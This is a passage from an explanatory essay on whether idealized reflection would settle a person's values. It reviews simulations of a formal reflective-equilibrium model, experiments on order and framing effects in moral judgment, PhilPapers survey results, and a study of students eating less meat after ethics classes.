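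The results also depend on the weights. This table's last column gives the median number of different end points per topic when Freivogel tried every starting point.

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | One start leads to one end point | Two starts lead to the same end point | Different end points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 16 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 22 |
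| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 33 |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 55 |

The share of starting points with a single end point hardly changes, but the number of different end points more than triples from the top row to the bottom. Freivogel thinks systematicity explains why the process increases agreement, since it limits the agent to a few neat theories. A theorist could therefore get more agreement by giving systematicity more weight, though that wouldn't settle Carlsmith's question of how much simplicity should count in ethics.

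### The larger set of simulations

In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) examined the model across a much wider range of settings. They generated 200 topics with six to nine sentences each, not counting negations, and 20 sets of initial commitments per topic (*Introduction*). They ran each set with 36 combinations of weights and four variants of the model, for a total of 576,000 setups. When several revisions tied for the highest score, they followed every branch, up to a limit of 400.

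The variants differ in how they calculate the score and how the agent searches. In the original model, each part of the score has the form 1 − x², where x measures how far the agent falls short, so small shortfalls lower the score very little. Freivogel and Cacean point out that the square has no particular justification, and they also tried 1 − x. The original agent compares every possible theory or set of commitments at each step, while a "local" agent can change her attitude to only one sentence at a time.

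*General Ensemble Properties* reports that 58% of the setups had more than one position with the highest possible score. The average number of such positions was about five, with a very wide spread. So in most setups, even an agent who could survey every position at once would find more than one best answer.

Agents who worked towards an answer step by step often reached several end points too. The third column of the next table is the number of end points listed in *Full RE States* divided by the roughly 144,000 setups for each variant. The last two columns come from *Global Optima and Fixed Points*.

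| Search | Score | End points per setup | End points with the best score | Best positions reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 − x² (original) | 3.2 | 76% | 49% |
| Full | 1 − x | 2.2 | 73% | 33% |
| Local | 1 − x² | 4.1 | 33% | 27% |
| Local | 1 − x | 1.6 | 45% | 14% |

These averages are consistent with Freivogel's earlier finding that 77% of starting points led to a single end point. He chose weights that often produced end points meeting his strict standard, and he counted only those end points. In the larger set, fewer than one in ten of the original model's end points met that standard. A few setups with very many end points can also raise an average considerably.

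Changing the score from 1 − x² to 1 − x removes about a third of the end points under full search and more than half under local search. Critics of idealization worry about this sort of sensitivity, because a choice that nobody has defended makes a large difference to the result. The variant with the fewest end points, an average of 1.6 per setup, isn't obviously the best. It misses 86% of the best positions, so its agents may agree partly because they overlook good alternatives. *Trivial Endpoints* also reports that about a third of this variant's branches end in trivial positions, which it defines as a single commitment paired with a single principle.

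The same variant also provides some evidence that early differences can disappear. Its 1.3 million branches led to only about 228,000 distinct end points, or nearly six branches per end point on average, so agents who made different choices often arrived at the same position.

When faithfulness to the initial commitments had less weight, the best positions were further from those commitments and from each other. Someone who wants to free Ruth from the accidents of her upbringing might therefore give little weight to where she started, but her idealized selves could then disagree more.

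Freivogel and Cacean conclude that the model's behaviour depends too much on the details of the setup to support general claims about which variant performs best. There is even less reason to read any of these percentages as the chance that a person's reflection has a single end point.

### How much this says about people

The simulations show that an agent who starts from one set of commitments and follows a precise rule perfectly could still end at any of several points. Anyone who claims that careful reflection must lead Ruth to a single answer therefore has to identify something about her or the rule that excludes the other answers.

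It is much harder to say how often this would happen to real people, partly because the simulated topics are so small. Seven sentences allow 2,187 combinations of attitudes, while 100 sentences allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Freivogel notes that one philosopher's detailed application of reflective equilibrium to a single principle easily involved more than 100 elements. He expects larger topics to produce more ties and more end points. People also can't compare every possible position, so the local agents are probably closer to them in this respect. The share of the local agents' end points that were best fell as the topics grew.

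On the other hand, the model may produce more ties than real convictions would. Its commitments have no strengths, and its scores depend largely on counting sentences, so two positions can easily get exactly the same score. Beisbart and colleagues left strengths out to keep the model simple, and say they would be easy to add. If Ruth is even slightly more attached to one judgment than to another, that could break a tie. But this would make her answer independent of order only if her attachments stayed fixed while she reflected. If thinking about the convent first makes her more attached to it, the order could still decide between two nearly tied positions. Experiments on order effects suggest that people's judgments sometimes do shift this way.

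A simulated agent also works with a fixed set of arguments, whereas a person keeps meeting new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* allows that an equilibrium may be unstable for this reason. Ruth's apparent end point may only be the position she holds until she meets another argument.

Finally, the simulated agents never talk to each other. Freivogel suggests that people who discover they have reached very different conclusions should take this as a reason to keep revising. Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect that communication would greatly increase agreement, and compare it to courts following precedent. The comparison also suggests a limit to what such agreement would prove, because judges who follow a precedent can agree even if a different first case would have led them all to a different rule. Copies of Ruth who talked to each other might likewise all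 choose the convent because the most persuasive copy happened to think about it first.

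## Experiments on order, framing and extra reflection

Simulated agents follow whatever rule a programmer gives them, so they can't show whether Ruth would grow attached to the convent just because she thought about it first. Experiments with people provide better evidence. The experimenters vary only the order or wording of the cases, so differences in the answers are hard to attribute to differences in the facts. But nearly all of these experiments use moral puzzles about strangers, which are very different from choices between whole lives.

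### The same cases in a different order

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012) compared professional philosophers with academics in other fields and people outside universities. Two of its scenarios were versions of the trolley problem, much like the bystander cases in Freivogel's example. In Switch, someone can divert a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to stop the boxcar is to push a heavy man in front of it. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. The table shows how many gave both acts the same rating.

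| Group | Saw Switch first | Saw Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

Order mattered because people were less firm in their views about Switch than about Push. Those who saw Push first tended to call it wrong and then, to be consistent, called Switch about as wrong. Those who saw Switch first often approved of diverting the boxcar but didn't then approve of pushing the man. Philosophers shifted about as much as everybody else, and so did the ethicists, though there were only 91 of them.

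Other pairs of cases also showed order effects, but the direction varied. One pair compared snatching a life vest from a drowning person with failing to offer him one. Demaree-Cotton (2014) tabulates the results in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* When philosophers saw the snatching first, 38% rated the two as equally bad, compared with 25% when they saw the failure to help first. In a similar dilemma about oxygen, seeing the harmful act first had the opposite effect, lowering the figure from 29% to 17%. A theorist who wanted to subtract the effect of order from someone's judgments would therefore have to study each pair of cases separately.

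The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that some of these shifts could be reasonable, because a person may learn something from the first case that is relevant to the second. Someone who starts with Push might notice, when she gets to Switch, that diverting the boxcar also kills a man who was in no danger. This is a fair point about people new to these puzzles, but it is less plausible for ethicists, most of whom have known both cases for years. It also doesn't explain any difference that remains after everyone has seen every case.

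### Whether order reaches principles

Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for such a difference at the end of the 2012 experiment. They asked participants whether using one person's death as a means of saving several people is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing one death as a side effect of saving them. Anyone who answers "worse" accepts the doctrine of double effect, the standard justification for treating Push as worse than Switch.

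In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. The experiment also included a pair of cases about moral luck, such as two drunk drivers, one who hits a tree and one who hits a girl. When the order of both pairs encouraged philosophers to treat the cases in each pair differently, 70% accepted the doctrine, compared with 28% when both orders encouraged them to treat the cases alike. Among ethicists with PhDs, the figures were 62% and 29%.

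These results would matter much more to an idealizer than shifts in judgments about the boxcar cases. The philosophers had all considered the same cases before they were asked about principles. If the order of a few early cases can decide which principle someone accepts, and she then uses that principle to judge later cases, that arbitrary order could affect the rest of her values. Schwitzgebel thinks that many of the philosophers judged the cases first and then picked a principle to fit. A reader of his essay replied that good moral reasoning is supposed to go from cases to principles. That may be so, but anything arbitrary in the judgments about the cases will then carry over to the principle.

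However, order has not reliably affected philosophers' views about principles. Even in 2012, it changed their views about a principle concerning moral luck but not about one concerning acts and omissions. *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2015) reports a follow-up with a new sample, which did not find the effect again. In the follow-up, 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first, and 62% after seeing it second. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of seeing Switch first ran from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 6, which excludes the 16-point rise found in 2012.

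That doesn't show that the earlier result was a fluke, because the questionnaire had changed. Half of the new participants were told to reflect, and everyone answered questions about a disease and a nuclear accident between the boxcar scenarios and the questions about principles. Only 66 philosophers who were unfamiliar with the earlier research took a version close to the original, which is too few to settle the question.

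The choice of cases did seem to affect participants' principles in the follow-up. Half the participants saw Drop instead of Push. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a man through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. Philosophers who had seen Drop were more likely than those who had seen Push to say that harming one person to help several is *better* when the harm is face to face (32% against 22%). This suggests that the selection of cases someone reads can influence their principles. The evidence that order alone can do so is weaker, and the 2012 figures deserve little weight.

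### Asking people to think harder

An idealizer will say that these answers are hasty and that reflection would correct them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed the follow-up partly to test this. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to variants of the case or other ways of describing it. These participants also had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds compared with 49 on the first boxcar case.

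The order in which people saw the cases clearly affected how they judged them. On a scale where 7 is the worst, people gave Switch an average of 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. Of those who saw Switch first, 24% rated Push and Switch equally, compared with 45% of those who saw it second. Neither reflection nor a degree in philosophy detectably changed the size of the shift. The sample was big enough to detect a fairly modest reduction, though not a very small one, and there was weak evidence in one analysis that philosophers may be slightly less affected.

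Reflection did change people's answers, but it didn't make those answers less dependent on order. Of those who had to reflect, 39% gave the two boxcar cases equal ratings, compared with 54% of the others. Those who had to reflect also judged pushing or dropping the man more harshly. This is more awkward for idealized accounts than no effect would have been, because a theorist now has to say how much reflection the procedure should include, and can't assume that more reflection only removes error.

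Expertise didn't reduce the order effect either. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26% gave the pair equal ratings if they saw Switch first and 56% if they saw it second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The ethicists' larger shift could be chance, but it is no sign that they are steadier. About 40% of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem and double effect before the experiment, and order affected them at least as much as it affected the rest. This is a problem for any procedure that stops when the person feels she has made up her mind.

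Wording had an even larger effect than order. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. Some participants read that one programme would save 200 people, while the other had a one-quarter chance of saving everyone and a three-quarters chance of saving no one. Others read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that the first programme meant 600 people would die. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about deaths, and 32% did when they read about lives saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

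The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200. If so, the two descriptions don't convey quite the same information, and the shift might be rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect whenever it appeared, but people's answers to the second scenario they saw moved towards those that the first scenario's wording encouraged. Experts on framing also shifted like everyone else, though they presumably knew that the numbers were exact.

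Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene reported more encouraging results in 2012. In one of their experiments, people read either a strong or a weak argument defending consensual sex between adult siblings, which most people condemn. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only when people had extra time to deliberate. Reflection therefore made them more responsive to the quality of the reasons, as an idealizer would hope.

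In another of their experiments, some participants first solved puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, which made them more reflective. They then became more willing to approve of harming one person to save many. By contrast, reflection made Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants more inclined to condemn the man who pushes or drops someone. The two teams used different people, cases and instructions, so their findings don't contradict each other. But they suggest that "more reflection" can refer to different changes in a person. Markus Kneer and colleagues tried several ways of getting people to think harder about well-known philosophical thought experiments, and reported in 2021 that judgments hardly changed.

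Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann ran the most comprehensive test of expertise, which they discuss in a Daily Nous guest post, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. They adapted five familiar biases to moral cases and tested ethicists and laypeople on them. The ethicists still showed some of the biases, but had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases. This is a better result for experts than Schwitzgebel and Cushman found, although the advantage is small for people who have spent their careers on ethics.

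### How many people would change their answer

A shift of 20 or 30 percentage points in a group's answers doesn't establish how many people in it would have answered differently. Demaree-Cotton gives a fairly reassuring estimate. In one of the studies she uses, Nick lies to Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her. Participants rated the lie when Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% thought it was worse to lie to the friend than to the stranger, and when the friend came first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton infers that there is a 22% chance that order determined a randomly chosen participant's answer and a 78% chance that it didn't.

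Across the statistically significant effects in her survey, the chance that a judgment would have survived the change averages 80% and ranges from 60% to 96%. She leaves out comparisons in which researchers found no effect, and including them would raise the average. She is inclined to think 80% is good enough for a moral belief to be justified unless something turns up to defeat it, though she admits her intuitions about this aren't very strong. She also points out that many of the cases in these experiments are strange dilemmas whose right answer is hard to see.

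McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object that a difference between two groups doesn't tell us the chance that a given person's judgment depends on the frame. The 2012 results for philosophers illustrate why. Suppose 54 of every 100 philosophers would rate Push and Switch equally if they saw Switch first, and 73 would if they saw Push first. At least 19 of the 100 must then answer differently in the two orders. The number is higher if some people move against the trend. At the extreme, 46 would give equal ratings only if they saw Push first and 27 only if they saw Switch first, so order would affect 73 of the 100.

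Giving the same people both versions helps narrow this down. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did so for four types of moral framing effect and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. But with this design, people may change their answers even when the question stays the same. In a separate study, the same two researchers gave people the same dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart, and some ratings changed. Someone measuring the effect of a frame would want to subtract these changes. An idealizer can't, because if Ruth's answer depends on which week she gives it, the result depends on the procedure in one more way.

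McDonald and colleagues also combined 146 experiments, with nearly 50,000 participants, on whether people judge moral cases differently when the wording emphasizes gains or losses. In experiments that compared separate groups, the average effect was half a standard deviation. So if we picked one person at random from each group, the one whose wording encouraged a certain answer would lean further towards it about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect. But small studies with weak results seem to be missing from the literature. A statistical correction for this reduces the effect to 0.22 standard deviations and the 64% to about 56%.

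A defender of stable answers could reasonably welcome the small corrected figure, but McDonald and colleagues take their results to cast doubt on moral judgments that have no independent support. Both readings rest on a narrow analysis, which doesn't cover order and takes about 85% of its effects from the original disease problem or close variations on it.

How stable judgments need to be depends on what they are used for. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, argue that framing is a problem even if it changes only a minority of judgments. For idealization, the problem could come from the number of steps. Suppose a person's values on reflection depend on ten judgments, and each has an 80% chance of surviving a change of frame. If the chances are independent, all ten will survive only about 11% of the time. This probably overstates the instability,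 since many judgments won't matter much to her final values and some shifts will cancel out. Demaree-Cotton notes that nobody had studied how several frames combine.

Andow points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can also alter how strongly people hold an intuition without changing which intuition they hold. Strength often decides which of two conflicting judgments a person gives up. Ruth gave up the convent because her judgment in favor of it had a strength of 0.6, while her judgment in favor of having children had a strength of 0.7. If a different description of convent life had raised the first figure to 0.75, she would have given up having children instead, although she would have said yes to both ideas under either description.

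Some moral judgments also seem to resist order effects better than others. According to Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel's *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012), order changes only judgments about acts that people normally accept, and only when a case that they normally reject comes immediately before. In their experiment, 32% of people thought it wrong to divert the trolley in one order and 68% in the other, while the share who thought it wrong to push the man barely moved, from 76% to 80%. Only 25 people saw each order, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman's much larger follow-up found a small shift for pushing, but opinions about pushing are still plainly steadier than opinions about diverting the trolley.

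Demaree-Cotton adds that in research outside ethics, framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes and on matters that involve people personally. A change of wording is unlikely to persuade someone that torturing children is fine. Ruth cares far more about her own future than about imaginary boxcars, which should make her judgments steadier. But she is almost evenly torn between two lives, so a small influence would be enough to change which one she prefers.

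### What a better procedure could correct

None of these experiments looks much like idealization. Even the participants who reflected most spent only a minute or two on each case, learned no new facts about it, and had no one to argue with. The results don't justify concluding that someone with unlimited time and full information would still choose between medical programmes according to whether the description mentioned deaths or survivors.

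That particular mistake seems easy to correct. A procedure could show people both descriptions side by side and point out that 200 survivors out of 800 means 600 deaths. Anyone who had preferred the safe programme under one description and the gamble under the other would see that they must give up at least one of those preferences. The procedure could also present each pair of moral cases in both orders and flag the pairs where the answers differ.

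The next step depends on why the answers differed. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes a view on which people have several intuitions that may each be stable but are inconsistent with one another, and the framing of a question affects which one they express. If that is right, longer reflection would show Ruth that she has been inconsistent all along, much as Francene discovered that her holiday preferences went in a circle. Ruth would still need a rule for deciding which intuition to give up. If the answers instead differed because of random noise, averaging over many orders would help much more, at least for someone using the procedure to discover her values.

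Averaging works less well for principles. If half of Ruth's copies accept the doctrine of double effect and half reject it, none of them holds a halfway position. The copies could report that the matter is unsettled, and a theorist content with partial answers might accept that.

Another idea, which a reader suggested to Schwitzgebel, is to warn people about order effects before they start. He thought a warning could easily reduce the effect but might also amplify it. He and Cushman hypothesize that the effect arises partly because people want their answers to be consistent, and a warning could make them try harder to match their second answer to their first. Schwitzgebel also noted that if a warning made philosophers' answers stable, they might have stabilized in the wrong place.

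Of the laboratory findings, this wish to be consistent seems the most likely to persist in a longer procedure. A person who reflects for years can't reconsider everything at once, so she has to build on some of her earlier conclusions, and the more she builds on them, the harder they become to revise. More information would remove some of her errors, but it wouldn't necessarily weaken the pressure to stay consistent.

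Something similar may have happened to moral philosophy as a whole. In the Loop case, the sidetrack curves back towards the five people, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one person on the loop. Many philosophers think it is permissible to divert the trolley, even though doing so uses that person's body to save the five. In 2008, Michael Otsuka wondered whether they think this only because they first encountered Loop alongside Switch. An experiment covered in Demaree-Cotton's survey gives this some support. Of the people who had just seen a case like Push, 56% disagreed that diverting the trolley in Loop was permissible, compared with 34% of those who had just seen Switch.

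If early exposure had a lasting effect, we might expect philosophers' published conclusions to vary with the order in which they present the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship. Philosophers may not present cases in the order they first considered them, but the result is a small piece of evidence that years of reflection can remove an effect that persists after a minute or two of reflection.

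## What long reflection has done to philosophers' moral views

No one has run an experiment in which people reflect for thirty years on what to value, so professional philosophers are the nearest substitute. Many of them have been studying the best arguments against their own views and replying to well-informed critics for decades, which is much closer to idealization than answering a questionnaire for a minute or two.

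Philosophers are still an imperfect substitute for idealized people. They don't have full information, and a philosopher of physics may not have thought hard about ethics since graduate school. They also build careers on defending positions they have published, which gives them a reason not to change their minds. And in surveys they mostly report which general views they think are correct, while an idealized Ruth has to decide what she wants for her own life.

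### What philosophers say they believe

In 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked fellow philosophers thirty questions in the first PhilPapers Survey. *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* reports that 931 of the 1,974 philosophers in their target group at 99 leading departments responded (47%). In 2020, they asked up to 100 questions and invited 7,685 philosophers from a much wider range of departments, of whom 1,785 (23%) completed the survey.

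Because so many people didn't respond, the 2020 answers may be unrepresentative. Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the answers to match the gender and specialisms of the whole target group, and few figures changed by more than three percentage points. But they couldn't correct for differences they had no way to measure.

The table shows the share of respondents in 2020 who accepted or leaned towards each answer. People could endorse more than one answer, so a row can add up to more than 100%.

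| Question | Answers | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Which theory of right action? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% | 18% |
| Divert the trolley from five people to one? | Yes 63%, no 13% | 23% |
| Push a man off a footbridge to save five? | Yes 22%, no 56% | 22% |
| Enter the experience machine? | Yes 13%, no 77% | 10% |
| What makes a life go well? | Objective list 53%, desire satisfaction 19%, pleasure or experience 13% | 20% |

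Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better outcomes, and virtue ethicists start from good character. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give a person any experiences she liked while she lay in a laboratory believing they were real.

Philosophers agree much more about these cases than about theories. Of those who gave a plain yes or no, 83% would divert the trolley and 85% would stay out of the machine, but no theory of right action was accepted by even two-fifths of respondents. The last row also fits poorly with idealized accounts of well-being, most of which are theories of desire satisfaction, because a majority of respondents think that some things are good for people whether or not they want them.

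The refusals of the machine are harder to interpret, because the respondents have never been inside it. As with Carlsmith's bliss machine, a theorist who thinks being informed includes trying the machine could treat the 77% as uninformed, however long they have thought about it.

### The same people eleven years later

Some philosophers answered both surveys, and their answers are the best available evidence about whether their views keep changing. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers asked about moral theories and the trolley case, but not about the footbridge case or the experience machine.

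| Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Deontology | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Virtue ethics | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Other or no single theory | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| Divert the trolley | 74.8% | 67.4% |
| Don't divert it | 6.2% | 10.7% |
| Other or no single answer | 19.0% | 21.9% |

These figures count only people who endorsed a single option, and the 2020 survey made it easier to endorse several. To allow for this, Bourget and Chalmers compared each answer's change with the average change for the listed answers to the same question. On that measure, most changes across the thirty questions were under two points, which fits the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. The largest was a gain of 5.9 points for not diverting the trolley.

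However, these are net changes, so switches in opposite directions cancel out. At least 8% of the returning philosophers must have changed their answer about moral theory to produce the shifts in the shares of the four answers. The true number could be much higher if, say, many philosophers converted to deontology while just as many abandoned it.

The trolley case, on which opinion shifted, has long been the standard example of permissible harm. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose papers made the problem famous, once thought that a bystander may divert the trolley, but in 2008 she argued that he may not. If even this judgment can change after decades, a theorist can't assume that people will still hold their most obvious initial judgments after long reflection. But a net movement of a few points in eleven years suggests that most philosophers have stopped changing their views, or at least slowed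 down a great deal.

Settled views would help a subjectivist if reflection could not have led each philosopher to any others. But a philosopher might have stopped changing her mind because she ran out of new arguments, or because retracting a book is embarrassing. We can't test whether she would have reached different views if she had trained under a different supervisor.

### Who becomes a philosopher, and what they learn there

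The survey's largest differences between specialists and other philosophers concern religion. Leaving aside people who gave some other answer, 78% of philosophers of religion believe in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Studying the arguments might have persuaded them, but it seems at least as likely that believers are more interested in the subject. The same doubt applies to philosophers as a group. If people who already trust abstract argument are more likely to become philosophers, then philosophers' views show how reflection affects people of that sort.

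Some of the agreement about the trolley problem could come from philosophers' training and reading rather than from each philosopher's own reflection. Baumgaertner and Lassiter point out that a teacher who presents a thought experiment may also tell students which verdict most people accept, which nudges them towards it. Published papers then frame the debate for later authors. The respondents also had unusually similar backgrounds. About 80% identified with the analytic tradition, and more than half worked in the United States.

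Conformity can't be the full explanation, though. Bourget and Chalmers (2013) also report in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* that philosophers have quite inaccurate beliefs about their colleagues' views, so they would often fail if they tried to follow the majority.

If shared training makes philosophers more alike, their disagreements are better evidence of what reflection does to moral views than their agreements are. People who reflected in isolation would presumably disagree even more about moral theory. However, the profession also rewards originality, which might sustain some disagreements that would otherwise have faded. This seems less likely to explain a nearly even split among three theories that are all centuries old.

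### What reflection might be doing

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what people are doing when they reflect on a case like the footbridge, and how to interpret the survey depends on who is right.

For Rawls, reflection is a search for reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the search starts from judgments a person makes confidently when she is calm, reasonably well informed and has nothing to gain from the answer. Someone who would divert the trolley but not push the man can look for a principle that explains the difference, such as the doctrine of double effect. If she can't find one she accepts, she has a reason to revise one of her judgments, as Thomson did.

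The split over moral theories wouldn't have worried Rawls much. He allowed that even one person might have no unique equilibrium, and that both her initial judgments and the course of her reflection might affect the principles she settles on. This makes his account easy to reconcile with the survey, but also with almost any other result, such as 5% support for each of the three theories or 95% for one.

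The philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene think reflection should discredit some moral judgments outright. In 2001, Greene and colleagues found that brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered cases like pushing someone off the footbridge than cases like diverting the trolley. Singer argues that people recoil from pushing because their ancestors evolved around violence at close range, whereas killing by redirecting a trolley has been possible only for the last century or two. He thinks the age of a method of killing has no moral importance, so the reaction to pushing deserves no weight.

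On this view, the 56% who wouldn't push are still following an instinct that they should have stopped trusting. But the philosophers who answered both surveys became slightly less willing to divert the trolley, which is a little awkward for Singer. A person can treat the two cases alike by both diverting and pushing, as Singer would, or by doing neither, and reflection doesn't seem to favour his option. Defenders of Rawls's method add that it can accommodate Singer's argument, because a person can consider facts about evolution when she reflects. Singer objects that a method this accommodating is "close to vacuous".

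The philosopher Sharon Street argues that natural selection has influenced people's values in general, including the concern for saving lives that Singer wants to keep. If an evolutionary origin discredits a value, people have very few values left to reflect with. Street concludes that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values, so the conclusions people reach by reflecting depend on the values they start with. On her view, a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torture above everything else would not be making a mistake.

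Street would expect lasting disagreement among careful people who started out with different values. The survey gives this some support. Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophers' views correlate with their age, gender and nationality, traits they did not acquire by argument. Philosophers who believe in God are much less likely to think abortion permissible, with a correlation of −0.65. But the links with geography are fairly weak, and none of these correlations shows that the starting point caused the difference. A philosopher might oppose abortion because she believes in God, or she might have reached both views by thinking about what persons are.

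Derek Parfit was much more hopeful. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism (which asks what principles people could reasonably accept) and consequentialism agree about which acts are wrong. He compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. He also expected people's moral beliefs to become similar under ideal conditions, and thought secular ethics was still young.

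The answers are roughly what Parfit would predict at an early stage. Philosophers divide over theories but mostly agree about what to do, and about 15% of the responses on moral theory in 2020 combined more than one option. But virtue ethics, the most popular answer, isn't one of the theories he tried to unite. Philosophers also didn't converge on a single theory between 2009 and 2020. In departments comparable to those of 2009, deontology fell from 26% to 23% and consequentialism from 24% to 21%, while virtue ethics stayed at 18%. Those falls may only reflect the change in the answer options. Eleven years may also be too short to tell, though anyone who argues this should say how long would be enough.

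The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gives reflection the smallest role. He thinks people usually reach moral verdicts by intuition and then look for reasons to justify them. If he is right, philosophers differ from other people mainly in the quality of their reasons. They recoil from pushing someone in front of a trolley, as other people do, but they can cite a doctrine that supports their reaction. This would explain why they seldom change their minds and why the order of the cases affects their judgments about as much as it affects other people's.

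Haidt's account explains philosophers' views on eating animals less well. In 2020, 45% of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people ought to be vegetarian or vegan in ordinary circumstances. Many of them presumably grew up eating meat and enjoying it, and if they were only justifying their existing habits, they would have found it easier to defend eating meat. But they may have picked up this view from their colleagues, or the profession may attract people who already hold it. The survey can't separate these explanations, because it only records what people believe after they have become philosophers.

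### Students who read an argument about meat

Testing whether moral argument changes people means giving it to some and not to others. Until recently, few studies had done this. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, reviewed two laboratory studies of honesty and two sets of data on donations to student charities. The results suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect, but he thought there was too little research to draw any conclusion.

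Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer then ran a controlled study with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside (*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, 2020). Singer and Cokelet expected the teaching to reduce how much meat students bought, while Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable difference.

For one week, about half the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat. The students read a ten-page article by James Rachels arguing that it is wrong, could watch an eleven-minute film with footage of factory farms, and discussed the argument for fifty minutes. The other groups studied an article by Singer about giving to charity. About a week later, 1,032 students completed an anonymous questionnaire. Of the students in the meat groups, 43% agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the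 others.

Their purchases also changed. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students and focused on purchases of at least $4.99 to exclude most snacks and drinks.

| Group | Purchases with meat, before | Purchases with meat, after |
|---|---|---|
| Studied meat ethics | 52% | 45% |
| Studied charity | 52% | 52% |

In the limited data available, the reduction lasted at least several weeks. Most of it came from many students buying somewhat less meat. Among the students with enough purchases to check, only two were clearly vegetarian by the end, and one of them had bought no meat before the class either.

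This is impressive for a week's teaching, but the study doesn't show that the argument caused it. Students weren't strictly randomized. Teaching assistants chose their topic, and all those who taught the meat groups were vegetarians, some of whom told their students. Scientific American reports that Schwitzgebel suspects social influence mattered most and rational argument least, while his co-authors think argument may have mattered more. Strohminger, a critic quoted in the article, can't rule out a hidden difference between the groups and suspects that another nudge might reverse the effect. A separate test using $10 meal vouchers found no effect, with 10% of each group choosing a meatless meal, but it was small because only a third of the students used their vouchers.

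The finding seems to hold up more widely. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer followed it up with 730 more students in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, and they note that Jalil and colleagues also found in 2020 that students bought less meat after such teaching.

The differences between teaching assistants may be the most important result for anyone designing an idealization procedure. All the groups that discussed eating meat had the same reading, but the share of students who agreed with its conclusion ranged from 27% under one assistant to 59% under another. The lowest figure was about the same as for students who hadn't studied the topic. Some of this spread is probably chance, though Schwitzgebel and colleagues found it statistically significant. If the person leading a fifty-minute discussion can make this much difference, a description of a procedure that specifies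 only "exposure to the best arguments" is far from complete.

An argument may also push people away from its conclusion. Students who read Singer's case for giving to charity instead of buying luxuries were slightly less inclined to say they planned to avoid spending heavily on luxuries than students who had read about meat. They may have resented the challenge, or they may have better understood how much they would have to give up.

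### What ethicists do

A career in ethics doesn't seem to change a person a great deal, even if a week of ethics can change what students eat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite research, much of it by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, in which professional ethicists behaved no better than comparable people on a wide variety of measures. Philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is bad, but reported eating it at about the same rate.

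Schwitzgebel and colleagues offer two explanations that would reconcile this with the student study. One is that ethicists may follow their peers' behavior even as their own opinions change, whereas a class may alter students' sense of what their peers do. The other, suggested by the philosopher Eddy Nahmias, is that professors may have already made, as undergraduates, whatever moral changes philosophy was going to inspire in them. This would also explain why the philosophers who answered both surveys changed so little. It fits less well with the findings on meat, though, since professors' opinions apparently did change without much effect on what they eat.

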